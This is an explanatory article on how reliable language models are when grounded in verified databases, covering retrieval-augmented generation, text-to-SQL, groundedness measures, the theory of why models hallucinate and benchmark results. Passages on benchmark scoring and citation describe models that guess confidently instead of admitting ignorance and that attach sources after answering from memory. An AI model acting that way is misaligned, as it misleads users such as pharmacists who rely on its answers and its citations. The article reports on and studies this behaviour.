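# Grounding language models in verified databases: how reliable are the answers?

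## What does it mean to ground a language model in a verified database?

Grounding a language model means making it answer from records it is given instead of from what it learned in training. The records often come from a verified database, which is a collection that an organization has checked and maintains, such as a law reporter, a drug register or a statistics database. The hope is that the answers will share some of the database's reliability.

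America.gov, a US government chatbot that opened in September 2026, is a large example. Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, quotes the site's description of itself as turning "29,000 websites into one". Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, describes it as using Google's AI to answer questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility from more than 29,000 official sources. At launch it only gives information. The plan is for it to support forms, applications and renewals from 2027, when a wrong answer about eligibility will matter much more.

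### Models, prompts and tables

A language model is a program that writes by predicting which word or part of a word is likely to follow the text so far, adding one, and repeating. The patterns it uses come from training on a vast amount of text and stay fixed once training ends.

The prompt is the text that a user or another program gives the model. It can hold a question, instructions and reference material, up to the limit of the context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can work with at one time. The model cannot use anything outside the window except what it retains from training. A small register fits in the window, but a national collection of court decisions is too large, so a system that uses one needs a way to choose which records to give the model.

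Many verified stores are relational databases, which keep data in tables with named columns. PostgreSQL's *Concepts*, a page from the manual of a widely used database system, defines a table as a named collection of rows. Each row describes one thing and each column holds one kind of fact about it, as in this small invented register of medicines:

| ID | Name | Ingredient | Status | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
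| M1 | Alvorin | tarvastin | authorised | 2009 |
| M2 | Besotan | tarvastin | withdrawn | 2012 |
| M3 | Corvelin | tarvastin | authorised | 2018 |
| M4 | Dexalin | lomifen | authorised | 2011 |

Suppose a pharmacist asks which medicines containing tarvastin are still authorised and were approved before 2015. The only correct answer is Alvorin. Each of the other medicines fails exactly one condition: Besotan is no longer authorised, Corvelin was approved too late, and Dexalin does not contain tarvastin. A system that overlooks one condition will therefore include one wrong medicine, which helps identify the condition it overlooked.

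Real registers have much the same structure, but with more columns. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes its tables through *Download medicine data*, and its website updates them automatically overnight. The EMA record for the cancer medicine Enhertu has a product number, an active substance (trastuzumab deruxtecan) and many other fields for dates, companies and procedures.

### Three routes to an answer

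The pharmacist could put the question to a model with nothing else in the prompt. The model would then have only its training to draw on. If the training text included articles about tarvastin from 2013, the answer may well include Besotan, which was on the market then. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) call this the closed-book setting in *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford-led study of legal research tools. Their example is a question about the year of a court decision. The model probably has the year for a famous case, but for an obscure one it can produce a realistic-looking year that may be wrong, and the wording won't show that it is a guess.

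The second route is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches the store for records that seem relevant and places them in the prompt with the question, and the model then writes its answer. If the search returns all four rows of the register, the model has all the information it needs, but it still has to apply the conditions itself, by the same process of prediction that produces the rest of its text.

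The third route hands the conditions to the database. SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases, expresses the pharmacist's question like this:

```
SELECT id, name
FROM medicines
WHERE ingredient = 'tarvastin'
  AND status = 'authorised'
  AND approved < 2015;
```

The first line names the columns wanted, the second names the table, and the part after WHERE sets the conditions. According to PostgreSQL's *Querying a Table*, the database returns only the rows for which the whole condition is true. Its example table has three rows of weather observations. Two are for San Francisco, one of them with rain, so a query for rainy days in San Francisco returns only the rainy one. In the medicines table, M1 meets all three conditions of the query above, while M2 fails on status, M3 on date and M4 on ingredient, so the query returns one line, Alvorin.

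When the query runs, the database checks each row against exact conditions, with no prediction involved. But in many systems a language model writes the query, translating the user's words into SQL (a task called text-to-SQL). If the model leaves out the condition on status, the database will still run the query as written and return Alvorin and Besotan. A model usually also turns the returned row into a sentence. The third route therefore reduces the role of prediction but doesn't remove it.

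Some questions have no answer in the store. For example, the register has no column for prices. If a user asks what Alvorin costs, a system can decline to answer or say that the information is missing, which is called abstention. If it names a price anyway, that is fabrication, which means giving a specific answer to a question that the supplied material does not answer.

### Correctness and groundedness

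It is tempting to ask of any such system simply whether it gets things right. Magesh and colleagues split that into two questions, and the split is worth adopting. Correctness is whether a statement is true of the world. Groundedness is whether the source given for the statement supports it. The two come apart in both directions, as the register shows:

| Answer and the source it cites | Correct? | Grounded? |
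|---|---|---|
| "Alvorin is authorised", citing M1 | Yes | Yes |
| "Alvorin is authorised", citing M4 | Yes | No |
| "Alvorin is authorised", citing M1, the day after the regulator withdrew it and before anyone changed the register | No | Yes |
| "Besotan is authorised", citing M2 | No | No |

The answer is word for word the same in the first three rows. In the second, the statement is true but the citation doesn't support it, because M4 is the record for Dexalin. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) treats this mismatch as a failure of "faithfulness", one of several names for it. Magesh and colleagues give a legal example, in which an answer says that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*. The statement is true and *Miranda* is a real case, but the case is about police questioning. Checking that a cited document exists is therefore a very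 weak test, and they point out that a tool could pass it by linking every question to *Brown v. Board of Education*.

The third row shows the reverse case, where the model has accurately copied a record that is out of date. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a wrong answer can have a correct citation if the cited document contains false information.

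Magesh and colleagues define a hallucination as a response that is either incorrect or cites a source that does not support it. Every row of the table except the first would count. This is harsh on the third row, where the model did its job, though knowing where the error came from does not help a pharmacist who acts on the answer. Magesh and colleagues classify a true answer with no citation as incomplete rather than hallucinated, because it makes no false claim about any source.

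Some features of their scheme suit legal research better than databases. They assess groundedness only for correct answers, so the last two rows of the table would both count as "incorrect". That may be enough for someone choosing between products, but an engineer repairing the system needs to know whether the record was wrong or the model misread it. They also count a partly correct answer as correct, which is lenient when the question asks for a list. If the register held two qualifying medicines, an answer naming only one would pass.

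The meaning of "grounded" varies between studies. In computer science it usually means that an answer sticks to the documents supplied, whatever their quality. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test built on Canadian case law, uses the word this way. It breaks an answer into single claims and measures what fraction of them the supplied evidence supports, "rather than independent legal correctness". Magesh and colleagues use a stricter definition. If the search fetches a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the model reports it accurately, the answer is grounded by the computer-science measure but not by theirs. Percentages from the two kinds of study therefore cannot be compared without a correction. The computer-science sense is more useful for a database because it keeps faults in the search or the database from being blamed on the model.

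### What "verified" covers

California's assistant for public services, AskCA, shows how people commonly use the word "verified". In *Newsom Unveils AskCA, AI Assistant to Help Californians Navigate State Services*, the California Governor's Office (2026) writes that experts across state government inform the responses "so answers are backed by verified sources". Here "verified" describes the sources, not the answers. An official may have checked the page on disaster relief, but cannot have checked in advance what AskCA will write about it for a particular user.

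What counts as verification also varies. A clerk may compare each new row with the decision it records, or someone may recheck existing entries later. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of medical trials, has a field for the date of last verification. *What definitions apply to this part?*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), defines this as the date on which the "responsible party" last verified the whole record, even if nothing changed. The responsible party is the trial's sponsor, or an investigator whom the sponsor designates. So "verified" here means that the people who run the trial have reviewed their own entry, which is useful but is not an independent check.

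According to *Glossary Definition*, an archived entry from the same register's glossary, the site displayed a trial's recruiting status as "Unknown" if nobody had confirmed it within two years. A model working from that record could then report that the status was uncertain. Most tables have no such rule, so an old "authorised" looks the same as a recent one.

A store can also be versioned, meaning that it keeps dated earlier states so a reader can check what a record contained on a given day. Legislation works like this. The consolidated text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), on electronic identification, incorporates later amendments into the original and marks the source of each passage. But it opens with a notice that it has no legal effect and that the authentic versions are in the Official Journal. The eCFR carries a similar warning, so in both cases the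 copy that is easiest for software to use is not the one with legal authority.

Finally, an organisation can formally take responsibility for the data. The same European regulation defines an "authentic source" as a repository, held under the responsibility of a public body or private entity, that counts as a primary source of the information or that law or administrative practice recognises as authentic. It defines an "electronic seal" as data attached to other data to ensure "origin and integrity". A seal on the register would let the pharmacist confirm who issued the file and that nobody had altered it since. But if the clerk had typed 2009 for a medicine approved in 2019, the file would pass this check with the wrong date in it. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023), a draft standard for digitally checkable documents from the web's main standards body, states that the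 verifiability of a credential "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein".

Verification is still useful. For some facts, an official register is close to definitive. A medicine, for example, is authorised only because an authority decided that it should be. The likely error in such cases is delay, as when a decision made on Monday reaches the database on Wednesday. For other facts, such as how many patients enrolled in a trial, the register contains what someone reported, which can be wrong from the start.

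### Where errors enter

An error can enter the answer on the pharmacist's screen at four points: the database, the selection of records, the model's reading of those records, and the link from the answer to its source. Magesh and colleagues similarly observe that any intermediate step in a retrieval system can introduce a mistake.

Suppose the system answers "Alvorin and Besotan". The store may be out of date because nobody changed Besotan's status when the regulator withdrew it. The selection may have failed because the query lacked the condition on status, or because a text search fetched the 2012 notice of Besotan's approval and missed the later notice of its withdrawal. Or the model may have listed Besotan even though the prompt contained the right row, marked "withdrawn". The pharmacist sees the same wrong answer in each case, but the remedies have little in common. For example, a better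 model would not correct an outdated row.

Even a careful reader can misread an accurate record. One EMA record concerns Imfinzi, an AstraZeneca medicine authorised in September 2018, and gives its procedure status as "Application withdrawn", dated June 2026. The company had withdrawn an application for a variation, EMA's term for a change to the terms of an existing authorisation. A search for Imfinzi would rightly find this record, but a reader could easily conclude from it that the medicine itself was withdrawn from the market in 2026, which is false.

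The link from answer to source can fail even when the answer is right. A model may invent a reference, or attach a real one to the wrong claim. Wallat and colleagues describe a less visible failure, in which the model answers from memory and then finds a document to match. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model that learned "Berlin" in training may cite a document that names Berlin as the capital, or one that only praises the city's night-life, because the word occurs there. In the first case, the output is identical to that of a model that used the document. With the register, the difference would become visible if M1 changed to "withdrawn". A model relying on the record would change its answer, while one relying on memory could still call Alvorin authorised and cite M1.

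## Why is a language model unreliable when it answers from memory?

For many facts, training does not give a model enough information to settle on one answer. In May 2025, a group of researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

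*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with this example and gives a theoretical account of such errors. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a vast body of text and becomes a base model. In post-training, the second, developers adjust the base model, often to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors arise in pretraining for statistical reasons and survive post-training because the usual tests reward guessing.

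### Writing is harder than judging

Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model should make certain errors even if its training text contains no false statements. Their proof compares writing with a task that looks easier, called Is-It-Valid, in which the model has to decide whether a given statement is valid or an error. A model that writes only valid statements must in some sense already be able to do this, since it avoids all the errors it could have written. A model that does this task badly will therefore also make errors when it writes.

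To make that exact, they take a finite collection of plausible statements and divide it into a valid set V and an error set E. "I don't know" counts as valid. Half of the statements in the test come from the training distribution and half come from a random draw among the errors. A language model can take the test because it assigns a probability to every statement. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the model's verdict is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". The central result is this inequality:

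```
err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ
```

- **err** is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of statements in the Is-It-Valid test that the model misjudges.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is usually tiny, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- **δ** measures calibration, meaning how well the model's probabilities match real frequencies. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the total that those statements have in the training distribution.

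The bound can be tight. Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and a model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model classifies them all as errors. This is right for the wrong dates but wrong for the true one, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

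The proof splits the statements at the threshold. Above it, the model's mistakes in the test are errors that it classifies as valid. Each has a probability of more than 1/|E| under the model but a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, so the model writes these errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test. Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid statements that the model classifies as errors, and their weight in the test is half their share of the training distribution. Apart from the gap δ, the model has to put as much probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest has to fall on errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

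This argument is informative only if δ is small, meaning that the model is well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If a model gave too much probability to its high-confidence statements as a group, scaling those probabilities down slightly would improve its fit to the training text, and pretraining adjusts the model to improve that fit. They also cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards.

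In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala summarizes the theorem as "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate". He adds that this can't be literally true, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Such a model is consistent with the theorem because it is very badly calibrated (its δ is large), since it puts all its probability on a reply that is much rarer in real text.

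### Facts that appear once

The inequality matters only when it is hard to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A model that has learned English spelling can judge whether an unfamiliar word is spelled correctly, but knowing a million birthdays doesn't help it judge another person's. Kalai and colleagues call facts like birthdays arbitrary because no pattern connects them. They derive a minimum error rate for such facts from the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training text. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

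It would be easy to conclude that the model gets those once-seen birthdays wrong. It may well have memorised them. They matter because of an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing: the fraction of a sample that occurs exactly once is a good guide to how often the next observation will be something new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text occur once, then roughly a fifth of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the model never saw. The full statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

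```
err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ
```

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The third term matters more than the round figure of 20% suggests. With 100 million examples and δ at zero, a singleton rate of 20% gives a floor of about 18%, but with one million examples it is under 8%. Kalai and Vempala had proved a bound of this type in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The later version also covers prompts and the option of answering "I don't know".

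A calibrated model can come close to this floor on the error rate. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen questions, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is at or slightly below the singleton rate, to within a term that shrinks as N grows.

The result helps explain why a model can give the right year for a famous court decision but get the year of an obscure one wrong. A model's memory is a poor substitute for a register because most entries in a register are obscure. If the training text included Alvorin's approval year in one notice from 2009 and omitted the years for a hundred similar medicines, a base model could still produce a year for every one of them.

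Language models also make errors for reasons other than rarity. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word was in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model for the task, since DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and reliably gets the correct answer, 1. The theorems also assume that training text contains no falsehoods. Real training text does contain them, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to raise error rates further.

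### Rewards for guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Of the ten popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

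Two hypothetical models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. On each of the other 40, their best guess has a 25% chance of being right. One model declines all 40, so it scores 60 and makes no errors. The other guesses, which gives it an average of 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and it ranks higher on any leaderboard that counts only correct answers. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive to guess, because a search may not return a clear answer.

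Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this target, but its own formula gives 3.) A model whose confidence in an answer is c can expect c − 3(1 − c) points from giving it, which is 4c − 3, and that is positive only when c is above 0.75. The expected scores for some other cases are:

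| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Target 0.5 (penalty 1) | Target 0.75 (penalty 3) | Target 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 3, the guessing model in the example above would drop from 70 points to −20, while the cautious one would keep its 60.

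Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams in India and the United States have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty openly, and that the change should be made in mainstream benchmarks instead of another specialised hallucination test. Without a stated confidence threshold, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bold one under others. Stating the threshold lets a single model adapt to each penalty, and a pharmacist could ask for a much higher threshold than someone looking for ideas.

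This half of the account is weaker than the first. Guessing is provably the best strategy under such scoring, but it would take experiments to establish whether scoring is the main reason hallucinations persist, and the paper has none that train the same model under both rules. Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". The remedy also depends on the model having a usable estimate of its own confidence, because a model that assigns 90% confidence to its false answers would keep giving them.

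### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, which they say is true only of base models. As a counterexample, they describe a system with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers a fixed list of questions, such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, does well-formed sums, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". If the database is right, the system never hallucinates. Vempala likewise sees no reason why post-training could not bring hallucination "all the way down to zero in principle".

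*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that no language model can learn all computable functions. It defines hallucination as any inconsistency between a computable model and a computable function that gives the true answers, so any model that people use as a general problem solver will hallucinate somewhere. The usual proof of such a result is a diagonal argument, which lists all the possible models and constructs a truth function that disagrees with the first model on the first question, with the second model on the second question, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

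The two results are compatible because they start from different assumptions. Kalai and colleagues treat "I don't know" as a valid response, whereas under Xu and colleagues' definition it appears to count as a failure to match the truth function. The scope also differs, since the database-and-calculator system answers only a short list of questions, while a general problem solver must handle every question. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) mentions a related condition in its title, an open world, where new questions keep arriving that no fixed list or training set has covered.

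Proving that a model will make some errors doesn't show that it will make them often. The first is easy to prove, since, as Kalai and Vempala remarked in 2023, a model that gives every string a positive probability will hallucinate with positive probability. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) raises this distinction against the diagonal arguments. The existence of a question that defeats a model doesn't show how often users will ask it. Registers of medicines aren't designed to defeat a particular model, so the diagonal theorems have little bearing on the pharmacist. The singleton bound is more relevant because it concerns a rate and applies to the kind of obscure fact that registers hold.

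For practical purposes, Kalai and colleagues have the stronger argument, but they establish only that a system can always avoid false answers by answering fewer questions. How many it would then leave unanswered has to be measured.

### How current models do without retrieval

The benchmark AA-Omniscience scores both factual recall and the ability to abstain. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) for the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 open-ended questions on subjects including law, health, business and software engineering, and models answer them without search or other tools.

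Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports three measures. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. The net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, adds correct answers and subtracts wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. This amounts to a confidence target of 0.5. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

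In late 2026 the leader on accuracy was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presented in September as the company's most capable model. It answered 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score was only 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%, from which its other figures follow by arithmetic:

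| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68 | about 22 | about 10 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59 | 4 or 5 | about 37 | 11% |

The model that knew the most also gave a wrong answer roughly two times in three when it did not have the right one. A model can know enough to be highly accurate and still have a high hallucination rate, because that rate depends on how it responds when it doesn't know the answer. A model that attempts every question and never gives a partial answer has a hallucination rate of 100%, however much it knows.

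However, the hallucination rate can mislead on its own because it leaves out correct answers. If Fable 5.1 had correctly answered the ten questions it declined or half-answered, it would be a better model with the same 22 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 100%. The share of definite answers that are wrong is more useful to someone reading an answer. Excluding partial answers, that share is about 24% for Fable 5.1 and 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. These questions are hard, so both shares would presumably be lower on everyday ones.

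Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized, as we would expect from the confidence targets. Without a penalty, Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 59. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the same responses would score about 2 for Fable 5.1 and about 45 for Gemini 4 Carbon. That comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.1, which might decline to answer more often if the instructions mentioned the penalty.

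Models have improved a great deal in a year. In the 2025 paper, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the best accuracy at 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively, so GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions. Artificial Analysis has since made the question set harder by removing questions that had become too easy, so the gain in knowledge is probably larger than it looks.

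Abstention has improved less evenly. The lowest hallucination rate on the page is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, which is good evidence that developers can train a model to abstain even while most benchmarks reward guessing. The tradeoff is a net score outside the top three, which implies that Argon answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

The incentives have also shifted slightly. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in the October version of its general Intelligence Index, 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating. Another 10% goes to a version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, that gives credit only for correct answers. A separate Artificial Analysis index includes multiple-choice questions from the same exam with an option to decline. This falls some way short of what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but in 2025 they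 listed that exam among the benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know".

The laboratories' own measurements are hard to compare with these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assesses hallucinations by the model's performance in cases that users had flagged, as does *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the company's October update on two cheaper models. Flagged cases are closer to ordinary use than exam questions are, but people flag the errors they notice, and hardly anyone would notice a wrong approval year for an obscure medicine. The error rate in flagged cases also can't be applied to all conversations, because the sample contains only those where something seemed to have gone wrong.

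OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes Astra's factuality as state of the art. Artificial Analysis names no OpenAI model in its top three for accuracy, net score or hallucination rate, although Astra was one point behind the leader on its general index in October. OpenAI's claim and these rankings could both be right if OpenAI's tests use more ordinary questions or let the model search. If the model could search, OpenAI's result wouldn't measure how reliably it answers from memory.

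## How does retrieval constrain an answer, and where does it fail?

Retrieval helps most where a model's memory is outdated or sparse. In July 2026, *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on current Australian clinical rules, classified 153 of the wrong answers that ten models had given from memory. Two thirds gave an Australian rule that a later one had replaced, 22% gave another country's rule, and 12% gave a value that no rule contains. Live web search improved every model, but accuracy still reached only 84% to 95%.

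### The steps of a RAG system

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name and basic design of RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and used these as their store. Splitting is still the usual first step, because search works better on short passages (often called chunks) than on whole documents. A row of the medicines register is short enough to be one passage, but a long contract becomes dozens, most of which don't name the parties.

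A second model, the encoder, then turns each passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. The encoder's training places texts with similar meanings close together. When a question arrives, the encoder embeds it too, and the system looks for the passages closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

```
cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|) = Σ qᵢdᵢ / ( √(Σ qᵢ²) · √(Σ dᵢ²) )
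```

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of the passage, each a list of numbers. The fraction equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lewis and colleagues used only the numerator, the inner product, which also depends on how large the numbers are.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with a crude embedding that gives each word its own place in the list, set to 1 if the text contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Alvorin's record might have seven words, "Alvorin contains tarvastin, status authorised, approved 2009". The pharmacist's question, cut to its main words, has five, "tarvastin authorised approved before 2015". They share three words, so the cosine is 3/(√7 × √5), or 0.51.

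| Record | Words shared with the question | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| M1 Alvorin | tarvastin, authorised, approved | 0.51 |
| M2 Besotan | tarvastin, approved | 0.34 |
| M3 Corvelin | tarvastin, authorised, approved | 0.51 |
| M4 Dexalin | authorised, approved | 0.34 |

Corvelin ties with Alvorin because neither 2018 nor 2009 matches 2015, and similarity can't express the condition "before". A trained encoder would give different similarity scores, but it would still place these records very close together, since they differ only in name, status and year.

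Many systems add a keyword search. The classic method, BM25, scores passages by the exact terms they share with the question, which suits product names and reference numbers but misses synonyms. Mala, Gezici and Giannotti, in *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe several ways to merge the two lists of results. One of them, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only each passage's position in each list:

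```
score(d) = Σ 1 / (ε + rᵢ(d))
```

In this formula, rᵢ(d) is the passage's rank in list i, and ε is a small constant that reduces the effect of differences in rank. If ε is 1, a passage ranked first by one search and third by the other scores 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75, slightly more than a passage ranked second by both (0.67). A reranker, which is a slower and more thorough model, can then reorder the shortlist.

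Finally, the system builds the prompt. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Wang, Ma and Kumar, 2025), a Google study, uses a typical one. It gives each retrieved page an ID and a title, and tells the model to answer only from those pages and to name the page it used. If the pages don't contain the answer, the model should reply "Answer not found in the given context".

The 2020 system searched once per question. By 2026, many systems use agents, which are models that plan several searches and use the results of each to choose the next. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) illustrates why this is needed with a question about the specifications of the server used in "Project X". The project's documents may give only the server's ID, so the system has to look up that ID in a second database. In Google's system,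 one agent plans the searches, another rewrites the question into simpler queries, and a third checks whether the results cover everything the user asked. If they don't, the third agent identifies what is missing and the system searches again.

### What the constraint amounts to

Lewis and colleagues wrote the probability of an answer y to a question x roughly like this:

```
p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)      (sum over the retrieved passages z)
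```

If a system uses each retrieved passage separately, the probability of an answer is a sum over the passages. Each term multiplies the weight that the search gives a passage by the probability that the model writes the answer when it has that passage. Most current systems put all the passages into one prompt instead, so there is no sum, and retrieval has its effect by changing the probability that the model writes each answer. It makes some answers much more likely and others much less likely, but it doesn't rule any out, because a language model gives every possible next word some probability.

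Suppose that a model working from memory alone would call Besotan authorised 60% of the time, and that having M2 in the prompt cuts this to 2%. About 20 in 1,000 such answers would still be wrong. Having M1, M2 and M3 together in the prompt makes this error easier to make, because the model has to attach "withdrawn" to the right name while two very similar sentences say "authorised".

The freedom to go beyond the retrieved passages sometimes helps. In one question set, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy from the passages would have answered none of them.

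### When the search misses the record

Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, tested a standard search on 362 non-disclosure agreements. These contracts are so standardised that two may differ only in a few details, such as names and dates. Each question had its answer in one contract, but more than 95% of the retrieved chunks came from a different one.

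If a search returns 20 chunks and only one comes from the right contract, the mismatch rate is 95%, but the model may still answer correctly. However, the other 19 chunks come from other people's contracts, which use almost the same words.

Reuter and colleagues attribute the mismatch to splitting documents into chunks. The encoder embeds each chunk alone, so a clause about how long information stays confidential loses its link to the companies that signed the agreement. To fix this, they have a language model summarise each document in about 150 characters, then put the summary at the start of each of the document's chunks before embedding them. This greatly reduced the mismatch across four collections of legal documents, although it remained especially high for non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies. Rather surprisingly, a generic summary worked better than one designed with legal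 experts.

Another option is to fetch more. Wang and colleagues ran a keyword search over Wikipedia and measured recall, the share of the needed pages that the search found:

| Pages fetched | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general questions) | 22% | 56% | 82% | 94% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 25% | 53% | 72% | 86% |

Even retrieving a thousand pages missed some relevant information, and a longer prompt can slightly reduce accuracy. When the number of retrieved pages increased from 100 to 200, recall on Natural Questions rose from 82% to 87%, but the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which read those pages, fell from 57.2% to 56.9%.

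A model cannot give a grounded answer if the search misses the relevant passage, and a pharmacist or lawyer who has to check the source needs a grounded answer. *StrucChunk* (2026), a paper on splitting legal texts, goes further and argues that no model can produce a correct answer without the relevant provision. The 11.8% above shows that this is too strong if taken literally.

### Passages that distract

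Some irrelevant passages do much more harm than others. To measure this, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave a model a question and a single passage that didn't contain the answer, with instructions to output "NO-RESPONSE" in such cases. The distracting effect of the passage is the probability that the model answers anyway:

```
DE = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)
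```

One example pairs the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born with a passage that gives his son Robert's birth date. The passage has the right surname and the right kind of fact, but it doesn't answer the question.

They applied the measure to seven open models, using 4,700 questions from four public collections. Irrelevant passages were more distracting when the search ranked them higher, and adding a reranker made those near the top even more distracting. This makes sense because a wrong passage ranks highly by resembling an answer, and that resemblance also misleads the model. In more realistic prompts that also included the correct passage, more distracting passages reduced accuracy more.

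A better search engine therefore doesn't remove this problem on its own. For the pharmacist's question, the records of Besotan and Corvelin are about as distracting as a passage can be, and any competent search will fetch them. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also finds that models give extra weight to claims that several passages paraphrase, and to whatever comes first, so three old notices of Besotan's approval might outweigh one notice of its withdrawal.

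### Answering without enough evidence

A passage can be relevant and still not contain the answer. For example, Alvorin's record is relevant when someone asks the price, but it doesn't give the price. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. The definition deliberately doesn't require that answer to be true, because a working system has to judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer.

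People labelled 115 hard questions, with the text retrieved for each, as sufficient or insufficient. The models' answers then divided as follows, in percent:

| Model | Sufficient: right | wrong | declined | Insufficient: right | wrong | declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 9.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 4.8 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
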